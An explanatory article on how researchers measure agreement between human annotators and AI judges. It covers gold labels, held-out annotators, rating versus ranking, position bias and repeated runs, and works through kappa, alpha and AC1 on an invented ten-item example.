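# Measuring agreement between human annotators and AI judges, and setting a gold label when annotators split

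## Annotators, AI judges and gold labels

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other language models. Companies and researchers use these judgments to train and evaluate models. They first hired human annotators to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, or to score a single answer. Since about 2023, they have given much of this work to AI judges, which are faster and far cheaper.

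To show that an AI judge can stand in for a person, researchers usually report the percentage of items on which its verdict matches a gold label, the single answer they treat as correct for each item. They usually make the gold label from several annotators' votes, and annotators often disagree. The percentage therefore depends on both the judge and the researchers' own decisions, such as how to settle a split vote or how much credit to give a near miss.

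### Ratings and pairwise rankings

Verdicts come in two basic forms. A rating is an absolute score for one response. A pairwise ranking is a choice between two responses to the same prompt, usually with "equal" as a third option. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 7, weighing its accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and their own subjective judgment. For rankings, they picked "response 1", "response 2" or "equal".

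A rating gives quality a number, but people find it hard to score something like a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. A comparison is easier to make but doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of ratings. Five responses to one prompt need five ratings but form ten pairs.

AI judges work in both forms. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice under its now usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The judge receives the question, one or two answers, instructions and sometimes a reference solution to grade against. It returns a verdict, often with a written explanation. Many current benchmarks use a simpler form of rating, in which the judge marks each criterion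 on a long checklist, or rubric, as pass or fail.

### Where the verdicts go

One use of verdicts is to train a reward model, which learns from many of them to predict which responses the annotators would prefer, and then scores new responses. Developers use the scores to select or reinforce better responses. The training verdicts tend to come from an AI because human ones are more expensive. Bansal and colleagues bought 46,500 pairwise rankings for $600 and 24,600 ratings for $150 from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They also collected about 6,000 annotations from people, but kept these out of training because the set was small and expensive to enlarge. They used the human annotations to study the feedback and to check the AI's verdicts.

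Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did the same thing on a larger scale in *UltraFeedback*. GPT-4 scored about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5, separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A reward model trained only on those scores picked the human-preferred response 66.8% of the time, averaged over four sets of human preference data, compared with 50% for guessing.

A judge can also score responses during training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses GRPO, a training method that samples several responses to one query and trains the model on the differences between their rewards. If the judge gives all of them the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group, even if the verdicts are defensible.

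Leaderboards also rely on verdicts from people or AI judges. On LMArena, a public site that began as a Berkeley research project, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and then vote for the better one, call a tie or reject both. The site still based its rankings on these votes in November 2026, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses AI judges instead of voters for its GDPval-AA leaderboard. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the firm draws one judge from a panel of three leading models, has it rank two submissions blind, and converts many such results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to turn wins and losses into a score.

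AI judges also grade benchmark answers. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, an AI judge marks the answers against 1,275 criteria. Every model attempts each task five times, so one model's score rests on 6,375 verdicts, which would be a lot of work for human experts each time a company releases a model. The score also depends partly on the judge. Surge AI, which created the benchmark, uses a different judge model from Artificial Analysis and feeds in the documents differently, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two companies' scores are not directly comparable.

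### Why agreement with people became the test

A judge's verdict on an open-ended question can usually be checked only against other opinions. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard for human preferences but "exceptionally slow and costly", and they measured how often GPT-4 agreed with a person. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 questions with follow-ups. On first-turn answers, excluding "equal" verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With "equal" verdicts included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

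The rate of agreement between humans was the most persuasive figure. If two careful people agree 81% of the time, it makes little sense to require 100% from an AI judge, and a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other starts to look like another annotator.

Other teams have since adopted the comparison. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experienced professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, which is a good reason to automate grading. The team built an automated grader but still recommends human experts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked model responses for rubric violations, with two annotators per response. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts gave pass-or-fail verdicts on individual criteria.

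| Source | What the raters decided | AI judge and person | Person and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Which chatbot answer is better, "equal" left out | 85% | 81% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of professional work is better | 66% | 71% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response violates a rubric | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *MKA* | Whether a piece of work meets a criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |

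A judge's agreement figure is hard to interpret without the human figure for the same task. The 66% in the second row would be a poor result on the task in the fourth row, where people almost never disagree. The rows are also not directly comparable, because the OpenAI team gave half credit when one rater said "equal" and the other picked a side. Yes-or-no questions also tend to produce more chance agreement than three-way choices, which is why many researchers add a chance-corrected coefficient such as kappa.

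Some developers now use agreement with human experts to decide when to stop revising an AI judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used by Forum AI, an evaluation company. Experts label a gold set, and engineers revise the judge until its agreement with those labels stops improving or reaches roughly the level of the experts' agreement with each other. The judge should do well on the gold set because it was tuned to it, so its score on fresh items is a better test.

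*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) pointed out that researchers had no standard procedure for deciding when a model may replace human annotators, and proposed a statistical one. A follow-up, *AltRA-Test* (2026), replaces one human verdict in a panel with the AI's and tests whether the panel's agreement drops. On real data, the models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the task affected the result most.

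### Gold labels and held-out annotators

Scoring an AI judge item by item requires one answer per item, and the simplest way to get it is to ask several people and take the most common verdict. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems' long-term memory, at least two annotators marked each of 300 answers correct or incorrect, and a third settled disagreements. The AI judge matched their labels on 92.67% of the answers. Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert decide contested items. Where they think reasonable experts differ, they ask a larger group, and they use a majority vote only as a last resort. The choice of rule matters, but under any of these rules, the final label doesn't show whether the annotators were nearly split or unanimous.

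Annotators whose own votes helped set the gold label have an unfair advantage over the AI judge when both are scored against it. Researchers can avoid this by using a held-out annotator, whose votes don't count towards the gold label, and scoring that person against it. Bansal and colleagues collected four human verdicts on each of 500 pairs, made the gold label from the first three and held out the fourth. Against these gold labels, the held-out human verdicts scored 62.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60.5%. The comparison is fair to both sides, but the human figure depends on who happened to give the fourth verdict.

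### Reliability and validity

Reliability means getting the same verdict again, whether from the same rater on another day or from a second rater with the same instructions. Validity means measuring what the researchers meant to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, distinguish the two by type of error, with random error reducing reliability and systematic error reducing validity.

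A judge could repeat its verdicts perfectly and still be measuring length rather than quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one by restating the list without adding information. Two of the 2023 judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, each rated the padded version higher 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

Researchers expect to catch such habits by checking how well AI judges agree with people. The reasoning, which measurement theorists call convergent validity, is that a new measure can be trusted if it tracks one that is already trusted. Chehbouni and colleagues object that there is often no established basis for trusting human judgment. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in language generation, which found that criteria were defined inconsistently, if at all, and that instructions to annotators were vague.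 The objection is strongest for loose questions, such as which answer is "better". It is weaker when experts check a specific criterion and nearly always agree, although they can still all be wrong.

There is also some evidence that annotators' first votes are less firm than a gold label makes them look. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The judgment may have included something they had missed, or it may only have been persuasive. Either way, a disagreement with a human vote is weaker evidence of an AI judge's error than it seems.

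High agreement can also be misleading. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines AI judges as validators for BLiMP, a grammar benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be acceptable and the other not. The AI validators agreed with the held-out human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But validators are meant to find the bad pairs, and a panel of AI validators flagged only 1.7% of the benchmark, while 5.5% was doubtful according to the human verdicts. Because most of the pairs were fine, a judge could miss many of the bad ones and still have a high average agreement.

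### Ten comparisons to work with

The table below shows invented verdicts on ten pairwise comparisons, few enough to make the arithmetic of agreement easy to follow. Four people, H1 to H4, and one AI judge each chose response A, response B or T, meaning "equal". The verdicts are not evidence about any real judge.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
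| H1 | A | A | B | B | T | A | A | B | B | A |
| H2 | A | A | B | B | T | B | A | B | B | A |
| H3 | A | B | B | T | A | T | T | A | B | B |
| H4 | A | A | B | B | A | B | T | A | B | B |
| Judge | A | A | B | B | T | A | A | B | A | B |

Suppose H1, H2 and H3 set the gold label and H4 is the held-out annotator, as in the design of Bansal and colleagues. H1, H2 and H3 are unanimous on items 1, 3 and 9. H4 agrees with them on all three items, but the judge disagrees with all four annotators on item 9.

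Three annotators split two to one on items 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10, with H3 in the minority each time. Their majority vote would give each item a gold label, but H4 agrees with H3 on items 5, 7, 8 and 10, so adding H4 would tie the vote two to two on those four.

On item 6, H1 chose A, H2 chose B and H3 called the responses equal. There is no majority, so someone has to choose a rule for setting the gold label. H4 chose B and the judge chose A, so no single gold label can match them both.

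## Collecting ratings and rankings that can be compared

An agreement figure is only useful if the annotators and the AI judge did the same task. If they used different scales, or only one side could answer "equal", some of their disagreement comes from the set-up. Nobody can easily separate that part out afterwards, so a team should settle these points before collecting any votes:

1. Use the same form of verdict, ratings or pairwise rankings, for people and judge.
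2. Fix the length of the scale and explain what the scores mean.
3. Offer "equal" to both sides or to neither, and define it.
4. Give people and judge the same instructions.
5. Keep votes blind and independent, so that no rater sees another's verdict.
6. Show the judge every pair in both orders.
7. Run the judge several times on each item.
8. Fix the output format and count the answers that break it.
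9. Store each verdict separately, with an identifier for the annotator or the run.

### The same responses, rated and ranked

Bansal and colleagues tested how much the form of verdict matters by collecting both ratings and rankings of the same answers. Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and, in separate queries, picked the better of two. The team then turned the scores into preferences, so that the answer with the higher score won and identical scores counted as "equal". They compared these preferences with the direct rankings on 42,000 pairs, and did the same for 500 pairs judged by people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

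| Preference from ratings, compared with direct ranking | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Ratings equal, ranking picks a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Ratings pick a winner, ranking equal | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same verdict on only about two pairs in five. In most of the mismatches, one method gave "equal" and the other gave a winner. The methods gave opposite winners in only about 9% of the AI comparisons and 14% of the human ones. These figures come from the paper's tables because its introduction swaps the human and AI figures.

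Whole-number scores produce many mismatches between ratings and rankings. A rater who thinks one answer deserves 5.3 and another 4.7 has to give both a 5, but could still choose the better one if asked. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6, and it gave both answers the same score in 57.4% of pairs.

The result is still worrying. When both methods picked a winner, they picked opposite ones 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people, compared with 50% for coin flips. The overall agreement rates, 42.0% for the AI and 40.6% for people, are also not far above chance. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of "response 1", "response 2" and "equal" would match on about 38% of the AI's pairs and 33% of the people's.

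The difference between rating and ranking doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, though. Thirteen people did the ratings and a different thirteen did the rankings, so the human figure includes ordinary disagreement between people. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ranking prompt had no "equal" option. The team asked about each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if the choice flipped. "Equal" in the AI's rankings therefore meant that its choice depended on the order, while in its ratings it meant two identical scores.

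Some reversals did come from different standards. On one pair, rankers preferred the denser response and found the other dull, while raters marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Scores also changed when raters saw the two responses side by side. On 58% of 500 pairs, the preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those implied by the separately collected scores.

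Whether people rated or ranked answers also affected which training data looked better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people ranked the answers, the reward model trained on rankings raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated them, the gains were 4.3 points with ranking data and 5 with rating data. The clear advantage of ranking data disappeared, though a 0.7-point gap is too small to show that rating data was better.

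### What later judges do

Later judges have been more consistent, though the problem remains. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted conflicts in the same way on 10,800 pairs, with scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores and comparisons conflicted on 28% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B's on 23%. The team balanced the pairs across score levels, so close calls were probably less common than among Alpaca's answers. Using 10-point and 100-point scales reduced the conflicts.

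The newer evidence also points to ties as the main cause. *PersEvalBench* (2026) used 403 pairs in which one response appropriately used what the system knew about the user and the other didn't. When five AI judges scored the responses separately from 1 to 5, the better one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in only about 1%. When the judges compared the responses directly, they chose the better one in 89.0% of pairs. Direct comparison settled most of the ties correctly, but it also produced more wrong answers than separate scoring.

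The gain from using comparisons was smaller with GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash as judges. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) measured how often each method ordered two items the same way human ratings did. Comparisons beat 1-to-7 scores by at most about four percentage points, and in some cases the two methods did equally well.

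Comparisons do seem better for ranking whole systems. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated how reliably one current judge could separate systems given unlimited prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the benchmark, when the judge gave scores from 0 to 5. It was 0.99 when the judge made each comparison in both orders, although that estimate is based on only 11 systems.

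However, comparisons also pick up differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the response a judge had rejected and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched to it in about 35% of comparisons, but only 9% of the time when it scored the responses separately. The team also tested pairs of responses that followed formatting instructions equally well. Separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge. When comparing the responses directly, the same judges called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

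Rankings are a good choice when the differences between responses are real but small. Ratings are safer when many responses may be equally good, or when a team needs to know whether any of them is good enough. Collecting ratings from human annotators and rankings from the AI judge, or the reverse, is a mistake because the judge then gets blamed for mismatches that would also appear if a single rater did both.

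### Scale length and the "equal" option

No range of scores is best for every task. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human and average AI scores with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical. Overall agreement was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. But agreement was highest on 0–10 for chatbot answers and on 0–100 for sentence similarity. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of scores and not the number of steps.

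Whole-number ratings on a short scale can hide a strong preference. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI judges of speech, one judge gave a recording the same score with and without extra silence about 85% of the time. When it compared the two versions directly, it chose the one with extra silence only 6.9% of the time.

The "equal" option causes a similar problem, because judges differ in how readily they use it. In *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark of AI research assistants for materials science, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 36 of 50 comparisons between two systems as ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated only five of them as ties and strongly preferred one system. An annotator who rarely chooses "equal" would disagree with Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of these items, even if the two never picked opposite winners.

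Prompts can also discourage a judge from declaring ties. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) requires the judge to choose a response unless the responses are truly indistinguishable. Annotators who are given an "equal" button without this instruction will probably declare ties more often than that judge does, so they should see it in the same words.

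### Instructions, blinding and order

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change an AI judge's verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions with two OpenAI models, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. If human annotators work from a detailed guide and the judge gets a one-line prompt, their disagreement could easily come from the difference in instructions.

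Annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they vote. Zheng and colleagues found that reading it can change people's minds, so showing it first would probably inflate agreement. When Anand had a person check an AI's coding of 30 research papers, that person saw neither the AI's answers nor the passages it had quoted. The judge shouldn't see the annotators' ratings either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the AI judges worked from a fixed rubric without access to the human scores.

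A judge may also favour whichever response comes first. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, and the worst-affected system gained 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so a study that always shows the new system first could find a typical improvement from position bias alone. Only 15.9% of the papers with judged comparisons in Anand's audit controlled for order.

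Swapping the order of two responses changes more verdicts when the responses are close. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared search results, and about 24% to 45% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. The rate rose as the results became closer in relevance. In *PersEvalBench*, where one response was clearly better, fewer than 10% flipped. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the closest pairs dominate such inconsistency figures but often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. Because a flip rate depends on the pairs as well as the judge, rates from different sets of pairs aren't comparable.

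Many teams record a flipped verdict as a tie, but they should keep both original answers in case they later want a different rule. Annotators usually see each pair only once, so shuffling the order separately for each annotator keeps one system from always coming first.

### Running the judge more than once

An AI judge can give a different verdict when asked the same question again, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On pairs of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 scored 0.27, a DeepSeek-R1 model 0.51 and Qwen 3 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3%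 of pairs. All three judges agreed with themselves more when deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source, where Qwen 3 scored 0.79.

If a judge changes its verdict on an item between runs, at least one run must miss the item's fixed gold label. Qwen 3 changed its verdict on 38.7% of pairs, and on those pairs no label could match more than two of the three runs. Its average agreement over the three runs therefore couldn't exceed 61.3% + (2/3 × 38.7%) = 87.1%. Its actual agreement with people was 71.9%, so changes in verdict can't explain all of the disagreement.

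The limit is even lower if the other rater is also inconsistent. Suppose a person and a judge both prefer A, but each independently chooses it only 90% of the time and otherwise chooses B. They both choose A in 81% of cases and both choose B in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time despite having the same preference.

The instability tends to be concentrated in a few items. Yagubyan had the two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but the worst pair reached 56%. The models were small, and the pairs were deliberately close. The order of the responses also varied between runs, so some of the differences reflect position bias.

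Combining runs by majority vote helps. In Yagubyan's data, an average of 11 runs was needed for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate on the summaries than a single run.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much averaging improves the reliability of ratings. If one run has reliability r, the average of k runs has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. A single run had a reliability of 0.748, and the average of five had 0.937, as the formula predicts. Averaging three runs would give about 0.90, which is most of the improvement with two fewer runs.

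Turning off the randomness takes less computation but works less well. Yagubyan found that it reduced flips without eliminating them. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, it was slightly less accurate than an ordinary single run, a difference within the usual variation between runs. It was clearly less accurate than the three-run majority. The setting also makes a judge's answers look certain on items where another answer was almost as likely.

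If the judge will give only one verdict per item in use, the team should report agreement for a single run as well as for the majority verdict. Showing annotators some items twice would also help. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks have no data on how often people agree with themselves, so nobody can tell whether the judges are less consistent than people.

### Keeping usable records

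Repeated runs are useful only if the judge generates a new answer each time. When Anand first repeated the judge calls, the service returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of them. The judges would have looked perfectly consistent, but Anand had logged an identifier for every response and noticed the duplicates.

A fixed output format, such as a single whole number or one of "A", "B" and "TIE", lets software read the verdicts reliably, but a judge may still return no answer. Some of Anand's judges reasoned at length before answering and returned nothing when the length limit left room only for a score. A team that drops these failures tests the judge on a different set of items from the annotators, so it should report how many there were.

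Human votes need to be recorded just as carefully. SummaC, the collection of summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, has only one human label per item, so no one can check how well people agree. Bansal and colleagues kept every vote, so they could redo their comparison with different sets of three annotators. The consistency figure barely changed, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

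Vote counts alone aren't enough either, because they don't show who disagreed. In the ten invented comparisons, H1 and H2 outvoted H3 in every split, but the counts would look the same if the three annotators had taken turns disagreeing. Recording annotator identifiers lets the team see this pattern and ask whether H3 misread the instructions or was judging by a different standard.

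## Measuring agreement on pairwise choices

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. H1 and H4 gave the same verdict on five of the ten invented comparisons, so their raw agreement is 50%. H1 and the judge agreed on eight, or 80%. With more than two raters, researchers often average this figure over every pair. On average, the six pairs of people agree 55% of the time, and the judge agrees with a person 57.5% of the time.

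The annotators fall into two groups. H1 and H2 agree on 90% of items and H3 and H4 on 70%, but pairs from different groups average only 42.5%. The judge averages 75% with H1 and H2 and 40% with H3 and H4, so it agrees with the annotators in each group less than they agree with each other. Its overall average is slightly higher than the human average only because four of the six human pairs combine annotators from different groups.

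### Cohen's kappa

Raters would sometimes agree even if nobody read the responses. Two people who choose between A and B by tossing a coin will match on about half of the items. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two raters get beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters' verdicts were independent but each rater still used every label as often as before. Multiplying the fractions of items the two raters gave each label, then adding up the products, gives pₑ.

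H1 chose A five times, B four times and "equal" once. H4 chose A four times, B five times and "equal" once. Their chance agreement is therefore (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41, and kappa is (0.50 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.15. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
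|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 90% | 41% | 0.83 |
| H1 and H3 | 30% | 34% | −0.06 |
| H1 and H4 | 50% | 41% | 0.15 |
| H2 and H3 | 30% | 35% | −0.08 |
| H2 and H4 | 60% | 42% | 0.31 |
| H3 and H4 | 70% | 35% | 0.54 |
| H1 and judge | 80% | 42% | 0.66 |
| H2 and judge | 70% | 41% | 0.49 |
| H3 and judge | 30% | 34% | −0.06 |
| H4 and judge | 50% | 41% | 0.15 |

With only ten items, all of these values are very uncertain. Researchers often estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They randomly draw items from the original set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, and then recompute kappa. They repeat this many times. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compared two AI models' labels for research papers, used 2,000 such samples.

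Agreement between ratings and rankings in Bansal and colleagues' 2023 comparison looks even weaker when measured by kappa, which is about 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.11 for people. The two methods matched only slightly more often than unrelated verdicts would have. GPT-3.5-Turbo had higher raw agreement than people but a lower kappa, because its labels would have matched more often by chance.

Those two values slightly understate agreement, though. Ordinary kappa treats "equal" against A as just as bad a mismatch as B against A, and most of the 2023 mismatches were the milder kind, with "equal" on one side.

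### Several raters and missing votes

Joseph Fleiss published a version for more than two raters in 1971. Fleiss' kappa uses the share of vote pairs that match on each item. Item 2 has three votes for A and one for B, so three of the six pairs match and the item's agreement is 0.5. In general, if r people vote on an item and rₖ of them choose label k, the item's agreement is the sum of rₖ(rₖ − 1) over all labels, divided by r(r − 1). The average over the ten items is 0.55, the same as the average agreement across the six pairs of human annotators.

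The four people cast 40 votes in total, of which 40% were for A, 45% for B and 15% for "equal". Squaring these shares and adding them gives a chance agreement of 0.16 + 0.2025 + 0.0225 = 0.385, so Fleiss' kappa is (0.55 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) = 0.27.

Because this calculation uses only the vote counts, different people can vote on different items, as often happens with crowdworkers. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, traces Fleiss' kappa to Scott's pi, a 1955 coefficient that also pools the raters' label shares, so despite its name it isn't quite an extension of Cohen's kappa. When two raters use the labels very differently, Fleiss' kappa is lower than Cohen's.

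The standard formula for Fleiss' kappa also needs the same number of votes on every item. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't, so it suits data with missing votes. It works with disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between votes on the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two votes drawn at random from the whole pool, without putting the first one back. If the pool has n votes and nₖ of them are for label k, Dₑ is 1 minus the sum of nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1)) over all labels. For the four people, Dₒ is 0.45 and Dₑ is 0.631, so alpha is 0.29. Alpha is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa only because the sample is small.

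Suppose H4 had skipped item 6. A team using Fleiss' kappa might drop the item, and the coefficient would rise from 0.27 to 0.33, because item 6 was the most contested of the ten. Alpha can use the three remaining votes, and it stays at 0.29. In real data, annotators may be more likely to skip hard items, so dropping incomplete items risks inflating the coefficient.

| Measure | When to use it | Four people, ten items |
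|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Always, as a starting point | 55% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters | 0.28 (mean of six pairs) |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several raters, equal numbers of votes | 0.27 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, some votes missing | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | One label dominates, though statisticians dispute this | 0.35 |

The choice has little effect here because people chose A and B about equally often, but it matters a great deal when nearly every verdict is the same.

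### When one label dominates

Suppose two raters check 100 responses for a rare safety violation. Both say "no" to 95 and "yes" to one. They disagree on the other four, and each rater says "yes" to two of those. Their raw agreement is 96%.

The raters agreed on 96% of the responses, and each said "yes" to 3% of them. Chance agreement is therefore 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.942, and kappa is only (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) = 0.31. If "yes" and "no" had been equally common, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92, a discrepancy statisticians call the kappa paradox.

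Gwet proposed AC1 to solve it. The formula is the same as kappa's except for chance agreement, which for two labels is:

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of "yes" verdicts. In the example, pₑ is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) = 0.96. With q labels, chance agreement is the sum of πₖ(1 − πₖ) over all labels, divided by q − 1.

Real annotations can look much like this example. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), two annotators compared 100 pairs of answers that were close in quality. They agreed on 96% of the pairs, but only one of those agreements was for the answer that the researchers had designed to be slightly better. The team reported an AC1 of 0.958 and left out kappa because of the paradox. If the other 95 agreements were all on one label, which would fit that AC1, kappa would be about 0.31.

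Gwet bases AC1 on the idea that each rater is sure about some items and guesses at random on the rest, so only the guesses can produce agreement by chance. When at least one rater is guessing, the raters agree half the time. Nobody can see which verdicts were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from the spread of the labels, as 4π(1 − π), where π is the proportion of labels that favor one of the two options. This estimate is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. AC1's chance agreement is half of this estimate.

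Gwet tested this with simulated raters who each guessed 5% of the time on a set of items, 95% of which belonged in one category. Kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, depending on the sample size, and AC1 was less than 1% off. Kappa is also sensitive to small changes when a label is rare. In the 100-response example, changing one rater's verdict on one response can raise kappa from 0.31 to 0.56 or lower it to −0.02, while AC1 stays between 0.94 and 0.97. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites other simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did.

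In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) object that Gwet defined "true" reliability using the same model of guessing that produced AC1, so AC1 unsurprisingly came closest to it. They also show that for two labels, AC1's "chance agreement" equals the expected disagreement between two unrelated raters who use each label at the same rate as each other. In the 100-response example, kappa's chance term is 0.942 and AC1's is 0.058, which add up to 1. As a result, the same raw agreement gives a higher AC1 as the labels become more lopsided, even though agreement by chance becomes more likely.

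In one of their examples, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items and never say "no" to the same one. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible when both say "yes" that often. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

This weakness is serious when researchers use AC1 to test an AI judge, because a judge that can't find any violations can still score well. Suppose such a judge answers "no" to all 100 responses, and a person answers "yes" to three of them. Raw agreement is 97% and AC1 is 0.97, both slightly higher than for the two raters who found a violation together, but kappa is 0.

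Kappa's defenders also argue that a low value can be a fair result. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who pointed out that high reliability is very hard to achieve in a very homogeneous population. If nearly all the responses are harmless, two raters have few chances to show that they can recognise a harmful one.

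However, a kappa or alpha near zero doesn't prove that raters are careless. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had AI judges assess the same 300 responses in six languages. Most of the responses were to requests for advice in areas such as finance. When judging whether a response was a refusal, two of the judges each gave the same answer across languages 99.89% of the time, yet their alpha was 0.00. One differing verdict among a judge's 1,800 would produce those figures. Another judge was perfectly consistent, but its alpha was undefined because it gave every response the same label, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

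Kappa is better at exposing a judge that never detects the rare label, and AC1 is more stable when there are few examples of that label. The counts themselves are more informative than either. In the 100-response example, at least one rater said "yes" to five responses, and both said "yes" to only one of them. That is poor agreement on violations, whatever the value of kappa or AC1, but five responses are too few to measure it well. The best remedy is to collect more violations. Violations would then be more common in the sample than in everyday use, so the new kappa would describe only the enriched sample.

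### What "substantial" agreement means

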